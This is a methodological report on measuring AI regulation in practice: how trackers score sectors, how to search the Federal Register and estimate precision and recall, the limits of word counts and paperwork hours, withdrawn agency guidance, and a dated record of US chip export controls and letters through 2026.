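Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a sector or risk, and depth is the share of those documents that score 3 for it. Finance and insurance appears in 93 documents, a breadth of 14 percent, and 36 of the 93 score 3, a depth of 39 percent. Health care and social assistance has the same depth but a breadth of 25 percent. National security appears in 415 documents, a breadth of 61 percent, and has a depth of 68 percent.

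The expert ratings come from a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts rated how vulnerable each sector is to each of the 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Hung and colleagues convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

gap = (rating − 1) / 4 − (documents mentioning both the risk and the sector / documents mentioning the risk)

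For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams, and that rating of 5 becomes 1. Only 20 percent of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. To get one score for each sector, Hung and colleagues square its 24 gaps, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight.

Another version of the score includes depth by replacing the sector's share with the square root of share × adjusted depth, where adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. The 0.1 keeps coverage above zero when documents mention a sector but none gives any detail. For example, if 30 percent (an invented figure) of the documents on fraud and finance scored 3, adjusted depth would be 0.37. Coverage would be the square root of 0.20 × 0.37, or 0.27, and the gap would shrink from 0.80 to 0.73.

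Finance has the widest gap of any sector when only breadth is counted. Its median rating was 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, yet it appears in less than 30 percent of the documents on any broad area of risk. When depth is also counted, finance and health care have the two widest gaps.

Hung and colleagues warn that their scores measure "documentary attention" and don't show that these sectors lack regulation. Finance and health care are among the most heavily regulated parts of the economy, but mostly under general laws, which AGORA leaves out. Regulators with strong general powers may have less need to write documents about AI, so a wide gap could partly reflect how much law a sector already has. The scores also give a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. Hung and colleagues advise using the scores only to rank sectors, because an expert's rating and a share of documents have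 no common unit.

Squaring the gaps removes the minus sign, so the formula penalizes a sector with more coverage than its rating would suggest in the same way as a sector with less. This matters little for finance, where the gaps mostly run in one direction, but it makes the score harder to interpret for public administration, which appears in over half the documents on every broad area of risk despite relatively low ratings. The calculation also still includes governance failure. Although the scoring instructions now exclude descriptions of ordinary oversight, the model found this risk in 267 documents, more than any other risk except security vulnerabilities. The appendix also swaps the descriptions of two risks, putting the text on weapons under fraud and the text on fraud under cyberattacks and weapons. This doesn't affect the results if it is only a printing error, but if the model worked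 from the same descriptions, the example of finance and fraud is really about weapons.

### Coding legal force and purpose

The 20-jurisdiction study by Schwab and colleagues comes closer to measuring constraints. They code individual provisions instead of whole documents, and they separate hard law, which is legally binding, from national strategies and from soft law, such as guidance and voluntary codes. They argue that existing trackers list instruments and their status but not the duties they impose, who has those duties, or what legal force the duties have.

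Their codebook also treats "confirmed absence" as data. If the researchers look for a duty to report serious AI incidents in a country and find none, they record this so that nobody mistakes it for a gap in the search.

These choices change the findings. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in all four areas in the study, from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only five have more than one provision in every area. Outside the EU, none legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A codebook that recorded only topics would show eleven governments with complete coverage and miss these differences. However, a provision's legal force doesn't show whether anyone has applied it.

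In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) measure a document's purpose instead of its legal force. They built scoring rubrics from expert interviews and text analysis for five policy goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They then used a model calibrated to these rubrics to score how strongly each of 883 AGORA documents emphasizes each goal. The researchers argue that general commercial models are a poor substitute because their scores vary with the prompt and hide the value judgments behind them.

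This shows more than a list of topics would, because one bill that mentions chips may aim mainly at security and another at domestic industry. But Carvão and colleagues measure relevance to a goal and deliberately leave out effectiveness, so a failed bill and an enacted law with the same wording would get the same scores.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern* uses a scale with a top score of 3, like MIT's, but its 3 requires provisions with enforcement. Only 2 percent of the scores reach it, and nearly all of those belong to the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. According to the essay, a 3 reflects intent and not effectiveness. Merging the two datasets would give detailed advice the same score as enforceable law.

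### Fields for measuring practice

To measure regulation in practice, a codebook needs at least six fields that topic tags don't supply. The table shows how a coder would fill them in for the truck section in 2026, soon after the act passes.

| Field | What the coder records | Truck section |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The party that has the duty | Companies operating driverless trucks |
| What they must or must not do | Each duty separately, and whether it is mandatory | Get an annual outside test; send in the results |
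| Penalty | The type and maximum, or "none" | Fine of up to $10,000 a day |
| Dates in force | Enactment, start of the duty, and any end | Enacted 2026; starts 2028; no end date |
| Whether it is applied | Inspections, fines, refused licenses or other evidence, with the date of the check | Not yet in force |
| Direction | Whether it tightens or loosens the earlier rule | Tightens |

Each row should record one duty, so the truck section takes two rows, one for testing and one for reporting. If Congress later changed "must" to "should" and removed the fine, two fields would change, and the direction would become "loosens". The same fields work for a general law that never mentions AI, or for a letter to one company if the letter's text becomes known.

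The dates need particular care because a collection can contain almost as many defunct laws as enacted ones. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that in the MIT project's April 2026 results, 44 percent of the documents that the model classed as hard law were enacted, 43 percent were defunct and 12 percent were still proposals. A duty can also start long after the first draft. Hung and colleagues found one federal provision that took 664 days from proposal to enactment, not counting any delay before it applied.

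Coders can fill in the first four fields mainly from the text. To code direction, they also need to know what the law required before, because a federal testing requirement that looks strict may loosen the law if it replaces tougher state requirements. The text can't show whether a rule is applied, so coders need inspection reports, court cases or licensing data. They also have to check again later, because a rule may go unused for years before an agency brings its first case. They need separate codes for "checked and found nothing" and "not checked", as in Schwab and colleagues' treatment of absence.

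A language model could draft the codes for most text-based fields, but people should check the rare and consequential ones, such as criminal penalties. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes sending experts the cases on which several models disagree and using their input to revise the codebook. This is an efficient way to find unclear instructions but a bad way to estimate overall accuracy, because the sample consists of hard cases and misses errors that all the models share. To estimate accuracy, researchers need a separate random sample, with extra documents from the rare categories, and should publish the agreement counts for each field.

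## Counting federal rules, notices and agency guidance

A researcher who doesn't want to rely on a tracker's inclusion rules can collect the documents directly. This is fairly easy for US federal rules and notices, because the government publishes them in the Federal Register, which anyone can search by computer. Guidance is much harder to collect, because agencies post most of it on their own websites and can take it down without telling anyone.

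### Building a dataset from the Federal Register

The Federal Register's website has a public interface that programs can query. According to its *REST API & Interactive Documentation*, users need no key, can look up any document since 1994, and can download results as CSV (a plain spreadsheet format) or JSON.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, used this interface for another purpose, to estimate how much of the text in government documents AI had written. Their search also suits a count of AI rules. They looked for documents containing any of five phrases and filtered the results by year of publication. A researcher counting AI rules for 2025 could set up the same search like this:

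| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Search terms | "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "generative AI", "large language model", "foundation model" |
| How to combine them | A document qualifies if it contains any one of the five |
| Document types | All four: rules, proposed rules, notices, presidential documents |
| Publication date | January 1 to December 31, 2025 |
| Fields to save | Document number, type, title, agency, publication and effective dates, regulation identifier number, full text |

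Researchers should search for each phrase separately and merge the results afterward, so they know which phrase found each document. The interface gives access to only the first 2,000 results of a search, so larger searches have to be split by date, for example into months. Researchers should also save document type as a column rather than filter by it, so they can later count notices separately from rules. A script on Apify, a site for data-collection tools, uses the interface's codes for the four types, which are RULE, PRORULE, NOTICE and PRESDOCU. The website's staff have already cleaned the data, which comes from print files that sometimes misspell agency names.

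Atkinson and O'Bryan's totals can't be used as counts. They have exactly 100 Register documents for each of 2021, 2024 and 2025, evidently because they stopped at 100 per year, which is enough for a sample of writing. They also cut off each document at 50,000 characters, which shortened 123 of their 386 Register documents. This would make the documents unsuitable for a study of constraints, because a rule in the Register opens with the agency's explanation and ends with the text that becomes law, so the cut removes the legal text first.

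Removing duplicates takes two steps. The same document will turn up in searches for several phrases, but each document has its own number, so a program can delete the repeats. Grouping the documents that belong to one regulation, such as a proposal, an extension of the comment period, a final rule and a correction, is harder. Most of these share a regulation identifier number. For example, in the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of very large AI models report to it every quarter. The proposal has the document number 2024-20529 and the identifier 0694-AJ55, and a final rule would have had a new document number but the same identifier. Researchers should publish both counts, because the number of documents measures how busy agencies are and the number of identifiers is closer to the number of regulations.

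The last step is to check a sample by hand. Atkinson and O'Bryan drew five documents at random for each source and year, 200 in all, and had a language model flag empty pages, garbled text and doubtful dates. Seven were empty or nearly empty, mostly because their real content was in an attached PDF, and none of the seven came from the Register. This check catches download errors, but someone still has to read a document to judge whether it regulates AI.

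### False hits and misses

A search can return a document that doesn't regulate AI, which is a false hit, or fail to return one that does, which is a miss. Two numbers measure these errors:

precision = relevant documents found / all documents found

recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

The table applies the five-phrase search to eight invented documents. A document is relevant if it constrains how private parties build, sell or use AI.

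| Document | Contains a phrase | Relevant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requiring reports on tests of large language models | Yes | Yes | Correct hit |
| Rule requiring drone makers to log machine learning errors | Yes | Yes | Correct hit |
| Grant notice for crop research that welcomes machine learning projects | Yes | No | False hit |
| Notice of an advisory meeting with a talk on artificial intelligence | Yes | No | False hit |
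| Rule requiring licenses to export chips above a set processing speed | No | Yes | Miss |
| Rule on testing "software that interprets medical images" | No | Yes | Miss |
| Rule on explaining "automated credit decisions" | No | Yes | Miss |
| Rule setting a fishing quota | No | No | Correctly left out |

The search finds four documents, and two of them are relevant, so precision is 50 percent. Five documents are relevant in all, so recall is 40 percent. The search's total of four is close to the true total of five, even though it finds only two of those five documents.

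A real example close to the lending rule is a 2022 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) on how lenders must explain credit denials. Its title, given in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, refers to "complex algorithms" and contains none of the five phrases. But the law firm Mitchell Sandler's *Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter* (2025) describes the circular as covering artificial intelligence and machine learning in particular. A search of titles would miss the circular, but a search of the full text would probably find it.

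Adding search terms usually raises recall and lowers precision. For a study of public comments on AI policy, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) searched the Register with eight terms, including the abbreviation "AI". The abbreviation finds documents that never spell out "artificial intelligence", but federal agencies also use it for avian influenza and for the active ingredient in a pesticide. The search returned 208 results. After reading the introductions, Tran and colleagues kept 40 dockets (files of related documents). The 19 percent they kept isn't an estimate of precision, because they also dropped any docket that had not led to a government response.

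The researcher can estimate precision by reading only the documents the search found. Estimating recall also requires reading a sample of those it didn't find. Suppose agencies publish 2,100 documents in a month and the search returns 100, of which 60 are relevant. The researcher then reads 200 of the other 2,000 at random and finds two relevant ones. That 1 percent rate implies about 20 relevant documents among the 2,000, so estimated recall is 60 / 80, or 75 percent. The corrected total is the number of hits times precision divided by recall: 100 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 80 documents.

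This estimate is shaky because it depends on two documents. If the sample had contained four, estimated recall would have been 60 percent and the corrected total 100. Reading more documents from the agencies most likely to regulate AI under other names, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Food and Drug Administration and the CFPB, would improve the estimate more than enlarging the sample evenly across agencies. The researcher then has to scale up each agency's misses separately, or the extra reading will inflate the total.

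Both errors can also change over time. If more agencies start mentioning AI in grant notices, precision falls and the raw count rises even though companies face no new constraints. The AI Index's yearly count of federal regulations, which uses a single phrase, has this weakness too. Researchers therefore need to check a sample from every year and publish the results by document type. Tran and colleagues similarly report separate results for each type of information that their language model extracted from comments. It found sentences containing citations with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.90, but authors' affiliations with only 0.76 and 0.65, a weaker result that an average would have hidden.

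### Counting "shall" and "must"

Counting AI rules gives a trivial rule the same weight as a strict one, even if the count is perfect. Researchers who study regulation in general have tried to measure strictness directly. The best-known attempt is RegData, a dataset built on the Code of Federal Regulations. QuantGov, the project behind it, argues that page counts are misleading because some regulatory programs run to hundreds of pages but contain few restrictions.

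RegData counts five terms that usually signal a duty or a ban: "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) explains that, to link these terms to industries, RegData's creators trained an algorithm on official descriptions of each industry and on Federal Register documents that name the industries they affect. The algorithm then estimates the probability that each part of the Code of Federal Regulations concerns each industry.

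industry's score = sum over all parts of (restrictive terms in the part × probability that the part concerns the industry)

A part with 200 restrictive terms and a 50 percent probability of concerning banks would therefore add 100 to the score for banking.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok used these scores to test whether federal regulation explains why Americans start fewer businesses than they did in the 1980s. They found that it doesn't, because the decline is about as widespread in lightly regulated industries as in heavily regulated ones. Other studies using the same measure of regulation reached the opposite conclusion. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism* attributes the disagreement to how the studies measured entrepreneurship, and finds that the decline is associated with higher regulation when the analysis allows the effect to vary by industry and over time.

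The main objection to RegData is that restrictive words differ greatly in what they demand. In The Regulatory Review's *Cutting Through the Rhetoric of Cutting Red Tape* (2018), the legal scholar Jodi Short lists nine features of regulation that word counts leave out. A requirement that a mine operator put the right phone number on a form counts the same as a requirement to maintain elaborate safety protocols. Many restrictions bind the government, for example by requiring fair procedures. Some restrictive words appear in questions ("Must I do X?") that the agency answers no. Other restrictions apply only to people who choose to seek a benefit such as a grant, and some are never enforced.

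The 2024 proposal on reporting by AI developers shows how these problems affect an AI rule. Its regulatory text contains RegData's five terms eight times. Five of these uses refer to companies' duties, but two of them refer to the same duty, to notify the bureau each quarter. Two more are in one sentence about the bureau's own questions to companies, which "must address, but may not be limited to" four topics. The last is in a cross-reference to "reports required" elsewhere in the text. The count also omits some duties. Companies "will provide" answers to follow-up questions within seven days, and the bureau can "require" them to correct an incomplete filing within 14 days, but neither wording is on RegData's list.

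A more serious problem for AI is that the reach of such rules often depends on a numerical threshold. The proposal would have applied to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the bureau had lowered this threshold to 10^24, many more companies would have had to report, but the count would still be eight. Similarly, changing the performance limit in a chip export rule would change the rule's reach but not its count.

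AI rules are also hard to see in RegData's totals. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?* that restrictive terms in the Code recently fell by 9,751, or 0.87 percent, which implies a total of about 1.1 million. Eight more terms would not visibly change that total. The industry classification that RegData uses also has no separate category for AI. For the 2024 proposal, the bureau chose the category for computing infrastructure and web hosting, which includes many firms that will never train a large model. RegData covers the Code, so it does not count proposed rules. QuantGov's tools are open source, so a researcher could run the same count on AI rules alone, but should report it alongside a hand count of duties.

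Word counts are also a poor guide to whether a rule tightens or loosens regulation. An exemption can add text, including restrictive words, while reducing what companies must do. One QuantGov dataset counts words such as "repeal", "eliminate" and "delay" in final rules as a sign of loosening. Its list includes "13771", the number of a deregulatory order from 2017, so someone has to update the list when a president issues a new order. Simkovic and a co-author propose replacing word counts with an index meant to reflect how much companies spend on compliance. They say the index covers more sources of regulation and better separates tightening from loosening.

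McLaughlin, who helped create RegData, now recommends reading each final rule and classifying it as deregulatory, regulatory, mixed, a delay or neutral, with word counts as a supplement. The official numbers show why. The White House's regulatory office reported 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones for part of fiscal year 2025, but only 218 of the 646 affected the Code of Federal Regulations. In their first audit, McLaughlin and Dariel Rozinsky classified 481 of 2,334 final rules, about a fifth, as deregulatory. One mixed rule exempts American companies from reporting who owns them but keeps the requirement for foreign companies. Reading thousands of rules is a lot of work, but two people could read all the final rules on AI in any one year.

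### Counting paperwork hours

The other general measure uses estimates required by the Paperwork Reduction Act. When an agency asks the public to fill in forms or keep records, it must estimate how many hours this will take. Kalmenovitz (2023), in *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure*, collected these figures for 1980 to 2020. Americans spent an estimated 292.1 billion hours complying with 36,702 paperwork regulations, and compliance took up 3.2 percent of all working hours in an average year.

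To estimate the burden on each company, Kalmenovitz compared the vocabulary of its annual report with that of every regulation. An algorithm trained on the most and least similar regulations then sorted the rest into relevant and irrelevant. For Boeing, the training examples included aviation safety rules as relevant and derivatives trading rules as irrelevant. A company's score is the total burden of its relevant regulations. Companies with a heavier burden lobbied more, hired less and took on more debt. Kalmenovitz cautions that these correlations don't establish cause, because companies and regulators constantly respond to each other, and that the hours leave out the benefits of regulation.

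Hours have an advantage over word counts because they give a one-line form and a long safety report different weights. But the totals are only as accurate as the agencies' estimates. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) found that the agencies it reviewed generally based their estimates on existing data, such as past figures. GAO's *Filling Out Those Federal Forms* (2018) reports that one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by about 12 million hours.

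Measuring rules by the hours they require has deeper problems when the rules concern AI. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report to the government on the most powerful models in development, including the results of safety tests. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that between zero and 15 companies would have to report. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Kalmenovitz reports that the annual financial statements of public companies take 14.2 million hours a year. Measured in hours, the AI proposal would be almost too small to notice.

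The reporting requirement might not have appeared in the data. The bureau planned to collect the reports under an existing approval for its industry surveys, and judged that 5,000 more hours didn't require a change to that approval's estimate. A researcher using the official totals would have recorded no increase. The act also generally doesn't cover requests to fewer than ten companies unless they are part of a general rule, which matters in an industry with so few leading developers. If an agency banned the sale of a type of AI system, the paperwork estimate could be zero, because a ban may require no forms.

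Paperwork hours are still worth recording for AI rules that work mainly through disclosure, as long as the dataset has separate fields for who each rule covers and what it prohibits.

### Guidance that isn't in the Register

McLaughlin calls guidance the "dark matter" of regulation. The term covers manuals, memos, answers to common questions and similar documents that never enter the Code of Federal Regulations. A search of the Federal Register finds only some of these documents, and often only an announcement rather than the text.

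The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, must authorize many kinds of medical software before a company can sell them, such as programs that look for tumors in scans. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what an application for AI-enabled software should contain, including a description of the training data and how the company will monitor performance after sale. The Register has only a notice announcing the draft, and the full text is on the FDA's website, so the query above would record the notice and none of the recommendations. A company can legally ignore the recommendations, but the people who wrote them also review applications, so a company that leaves out the recommended information can expect questions and delay.

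Counting restrictive words doesn't work for FDA guidance, because the FDA mostly writes "should" and explains that it means a recommendation. Counting guidance documents is also misleading, because some describe ways to avoid a burden. For example, under guidance the FDA finalized in December 2024, a company can describe planned updates to its AI software in the original application and, if the FDA accepts the plan, make them later without applying again each time. Guidance therefore needs the same field as rules for recording whether a document adds or reduces burden.

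The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, published guidance in May 2023 on how that law may apply when employers use AI to hire, fire or promote people. The commission removed the guidance from its website on January 27, 2025, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). TechTarget reports that the EEOC did so because the president had rescinded the Biden administration's orders on AI and the commission wanted its documents to fit the new order. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes similar removals at the Labor Department and notes that the underlying laws still apply. The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC's pages were still missing more than a year later.

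In a Federal Register notice of May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the circular on credit denials. It argued that guidance should not create binding obligations for people outside the government (RegReport, *Acting CFPB Head Vought Rescinds 67 Guidance Documents Issued Since 2011*, 2025). The bureau did not dispute the content of any of the documents, according to NCLC, a consumer law center. The withdrawal may not be permanent. The bureau would keep reviewing which documents to retain (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025), and it said it should not enforce or rely on them in the meantime (America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*).

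Taking down a web page adds no document to the Register, so a count based on a Register search would show no change at the EEOC. The CFPB's withdrawal of 67 documents would appear as one new notice. The title of the credit circular contains none of the five phrases, so the query would find that notice only if one of them appears elsewhere in it.

Neither withdrawal changed companies' legal duties. Mitchell Sandler took the CFPB's decision as a sign that regulators would be less skeptical of AI in lending, but noted that the circular had contained nothing new about the law. A dataset should therefore record a withdrawal as a change in guidance, not as the repeal of a rule.

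### Keeping copies of agency pages

Researchers would need a complete list of guidance to count it properly, and no such list exists for the whole government. A 2019 executive order told each agency to put its guidance in a single searchable database, but President Biden revoked the order in 2021.

To track changes in online guidance, a researcher can make a fixed list of agency pages on AI and have a program save each one every week, with any attached files and the time of capture. The program compares each copy with the last and flags any page that has changed or disappeared. A person then checks the flagged pages and records whether the agency revised, replaced or removed the document, and whether it gave notice.

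Public archives can fill in the period before the project began. The best known is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. Atkinson and O'Bryan relied on it for the Chinese army's newspaper and for China's science ministry, whose website keeps only material from late 2023 onward. Some universities also hold archives, such as the University of North Texas, which has an old copy of the Federal Register's page for developers.

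Archives have gaps, however. Atkinson and O'Bryan could not recover one 2025 announcement of ethics guidelines from the Chinese ministry, because the ministry had removed both the page and the two PDFs that held the text. Archives also save copies at irregular intervals, so they give only a range of dates for a removal. If an archive has a copy of a page from January 20 and finds it missing on February 3, the agency removed it between those dates.

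A missing page doesn't always mean that a document was withdrawn. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, redesigned its website in late 2024, it republished its old articles at new addresses. A program that only checked the old addresses would have reported a mass deletion. Before coding a document as withdrawn, a researcher should search the agency's site for the document's title and look for a statement from the agency. If neither search settles the question, the researcher should code the document as "not found" and record the date of the check.

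## Measuring export controls on chips and models

An export control bars companies from sending a product abroad without the government's permission. The United States uses export controls to limit who can get the chips that train and run large AI models. These controls are easier to code than agency guidance, because a published control normally specifies the product, the destination and the starting date. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also imposed controls through letters that it didn't publish, and for 18 months it left a major rule in the regulations without enforcing it.

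### The parts of an export control

Every control covers a defined item. BIS lists controlled products by code, and the code for the most powerful AI processors is 3A090. The definition rests mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The main threshold has been 4,800 since late 2023. A separate test covers weaker chips that have high performance for their area.

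A control also applies to certain destinations. For AI chips, the most important are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China. Since November 2023, the controls have also depended on where the buyer is headquartered. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a license to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is in a third country.

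Within that scope, the exporter must get a license before shipping, unless an exception applies. BIS also publishes a review policy describing how it will judge applications. It normally refuses applications under a presumption of denial, while under case-by-case review it weighs each one without that presumption.

A researcher can record all of these parts by date, as the table shows for sales of two Nvidia chips to a buyer in China.

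| Chip | From | License needed | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2024 | No | None |
| H20 | April 9, 2025 | Yes | Not published |
| H200 | 2024 | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| H200 | January 15, 2026 | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets conditions |

A dataset that recorded only license requirements would capture the H20 change but miss the H200 change. Researchers could also score the review policy as 0 (no license needed), 1 (case by case) or 2 (presumption of denial), but the steps are not equal, because moving from 0 to 1 adds paperwork and some risk of refusal, while moving from 1 to 2 can end the trade.

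### Letters and the filings that reveal them

BIS can use an is-informed letter to require a license for a product that would otherwise not need one, if it sees a risk that the product will end up in, for example, a military program or a Chinese supercomputer. It can give this notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days.

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The requirement also covered future chips with roughly the A100's performance or better. Nvidia reported this on August 31 in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and warned that about $400 million in sales that quarter was at risk. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, told reporters that it had received a similar requirement for its MI250 chip and didn't expect a material effect on its business.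 BIS released its public rule on October 7, six weeks after Nvidia's letter.

A letter can also make a published rule apply to a company early. The Bureau of Industry and Security published stricter chip controls on October 25, 2023, due to take effect on November 17. Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it on October 23 that the requirements for its data center chips applied immediately. The requirements therefore applied to the largest seller more than three weeks before the effective date in the Federal Register.

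Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one of the tests for less powerful chips begins. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory) or interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). The published thresholds for processors used neither measure. Nvidia disclosed the requirement on April 15 and expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips and parts it could no longer sell. AMD disclosed a license requirement for its MI308 chip and charges of up to $800 million. A researcher who knew only the published rules would have concluded that both companies could still sell these chips freely.

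BIS withdraws some letters without turning them into rules. In May 2025, Cadence and Synopsys, which make software for designing chips, disclosed that BIS had sent them letters restricting their sales to China. In early July, both companies reported that BIS had lifted the restrictions. The controls lasted about six weeks and were never published as a rule in the Federal Register.

These disclosures usually give the item, the destination, the date and the government's stated reason. Researchers should record the date the government informed the company, which was five days before the filing in 2022 and six days before it in 2025. To find more letters, they can search the SEC's public database for filings that mention a new "license requirement" and read the results. A search for "is informed" would miss many, because companies often write only that the government "informed" them. The most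 useful filings come from companies that make chips, chipmaking equipment or design software.

The filings still produce a biased sample. A company generally reports a letter only if the financial effect is large enough to matter to investors, so a letter that costs Nvidia $50 million might go unreported while one that costs a small supplier the same amount would appear. Private companies don't make these filings. Companies also paraphrase the letters and can leave out conditions that a coder would want. A dataset should therefore mark these entries as company disclosures and treat their total as a minimum count of the letters sent.

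### A dated record from August 2022 to December 2026

The table combines published rules with letters and announcements, and its last column gives their effect on what exporters could do in practice. BIS issued many of these rules, letters and announcements in clusters. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of rules from the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first weeks of the second Trump administration. The series includes BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

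| Date | Action | In the Federal Register | Effect in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2022 | Letters to Nvidia and AMD on chips for China and Russia | No | Tightens |
| October 7, 2022 | First public rule on advanced chips | Yes | Tightens |
| October 25, 2023 | Lower thresholds; requirement follows the buyer's headquarters | Yes | Tightens |
| December 5, 2024 | Wider controls on chipmaking equipment and high-speed memory | Yes | Tightens |
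| January 15, 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Yes | Almost none |
| January 16, 2025 | Chip factories must check who designed the chips they make | Yes | Tightens |
| April 9, 2025 | Nvidia's letter on the H20, with a similar requirement for AMD | No | Tightens |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | No | Prevents a tightening |
| August 2025 | First licenses for the H20 | No | Loosens |
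| September 30, 2025 | Affiliates Rule, on companies owned by blacklisted firms | Yes | Tightens until November 10 |
| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Yes | Loosens |
| April 7, 2026 | More time for chip designers to seek approved status | Yes | Delays a tightening |
| May 31, 2026 | Guidance on buyers with Chinese parent companies | No | Confirms an older control |
| July 10, 2026 | License-free chips for approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Loosens |
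| November 19, 2026 | Remote access rule; formal end of the Diffusion Rule | Yes | Tightens |

Five of the fifteen actions never appeared in the Federal Register, including two sets of letters that immediately stopped sales of particular chips.

Even for published rules, the dates need checking. One BIS website dates the release announcing the November 2026 rule November 15, while BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) dates it November 16. The rule took effect on November 19, and existing data centers then had 90 days to get licenses. A dataset needs separate columns for the announcement, publication, start and compliance dates. It also needs a column for who wrote the rule. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this one, but a count by agency would credit it to BIS alone.

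Announcements can also come weeks before the rules change. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to approved customers in China, but the rule took effect on January 15, 2026. A researcher who used the announcement date would place the change about five weeks too early.

### The AI Diffusion Rule on paper and in practice

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions that favored 18 close partners. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule gave exporters until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the changes and until January 15, 2026, to comply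 with the rest. On May 13, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

That announcement did not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. The formal withdrawal came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, about 22 months after the Diffusion Rule's publication. BIS states there that the rule was never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS removed most of the rule but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over certain foreign-made chips.

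A researcher who relied only on published rules in June 2025 would have correctly counted one new control since January, but would have identified the wrong chip and the wrong country, because two errors cancelled out in the total. The regulations required a license for a large shipment of Nvidia's H100 chips to a Polish company, because Poland was not one of the 18 partners, but in practice the exporter needed none. The published thresholds required no license for a shipment of H20s to a Chinese company, but a government letter to Nvidia required one.

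Deleting the Diffusion Rule from the dataset would create another error. For the most powerful chips, the rule had moved an older requirement to a different section of the regulations. That requirement covers sales to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other embargoed countries. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters weren't sure whether the older requirement had lapsed too, and their questions led BIS to issue guidance (Holland & Knight, 2026). On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied, because it predated the Diffusion Rule and so fell outside the non-enforcement policy.

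Researchers should therefore record the status of each provision rather than of the whole rule. For the Diffusion Rule, the worldwide license requirement would be "published, not enforced" from May 2025 to November 2026, while the headquarters-based requirement would be "in force" from November 2023 onward. The May 2026 guidance would be recorded as a confirmation, with no change in status. Some exporters may have acted as if the headquarters-based requirement had lapsed, so the dataset should also note a year of legal doubt.

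BIS can also stop applying a rule by formal notice, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. In September 2025, this rule extended BIS's blacklist restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by blacklisted firms. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) then suspended the change for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continued the suspension to January 10, 2027. Because BIS published both suspensions, a careful coder can follow the rule's status from the Federal Register alone, but a simple count of documents would record three rules for a control that was in force for about six weeks. The extension notice gives two publication dates for the original rule, September 20 and September 30, 2025. The second matches the Federal Register citation.

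### Coding the H200 rule field by field

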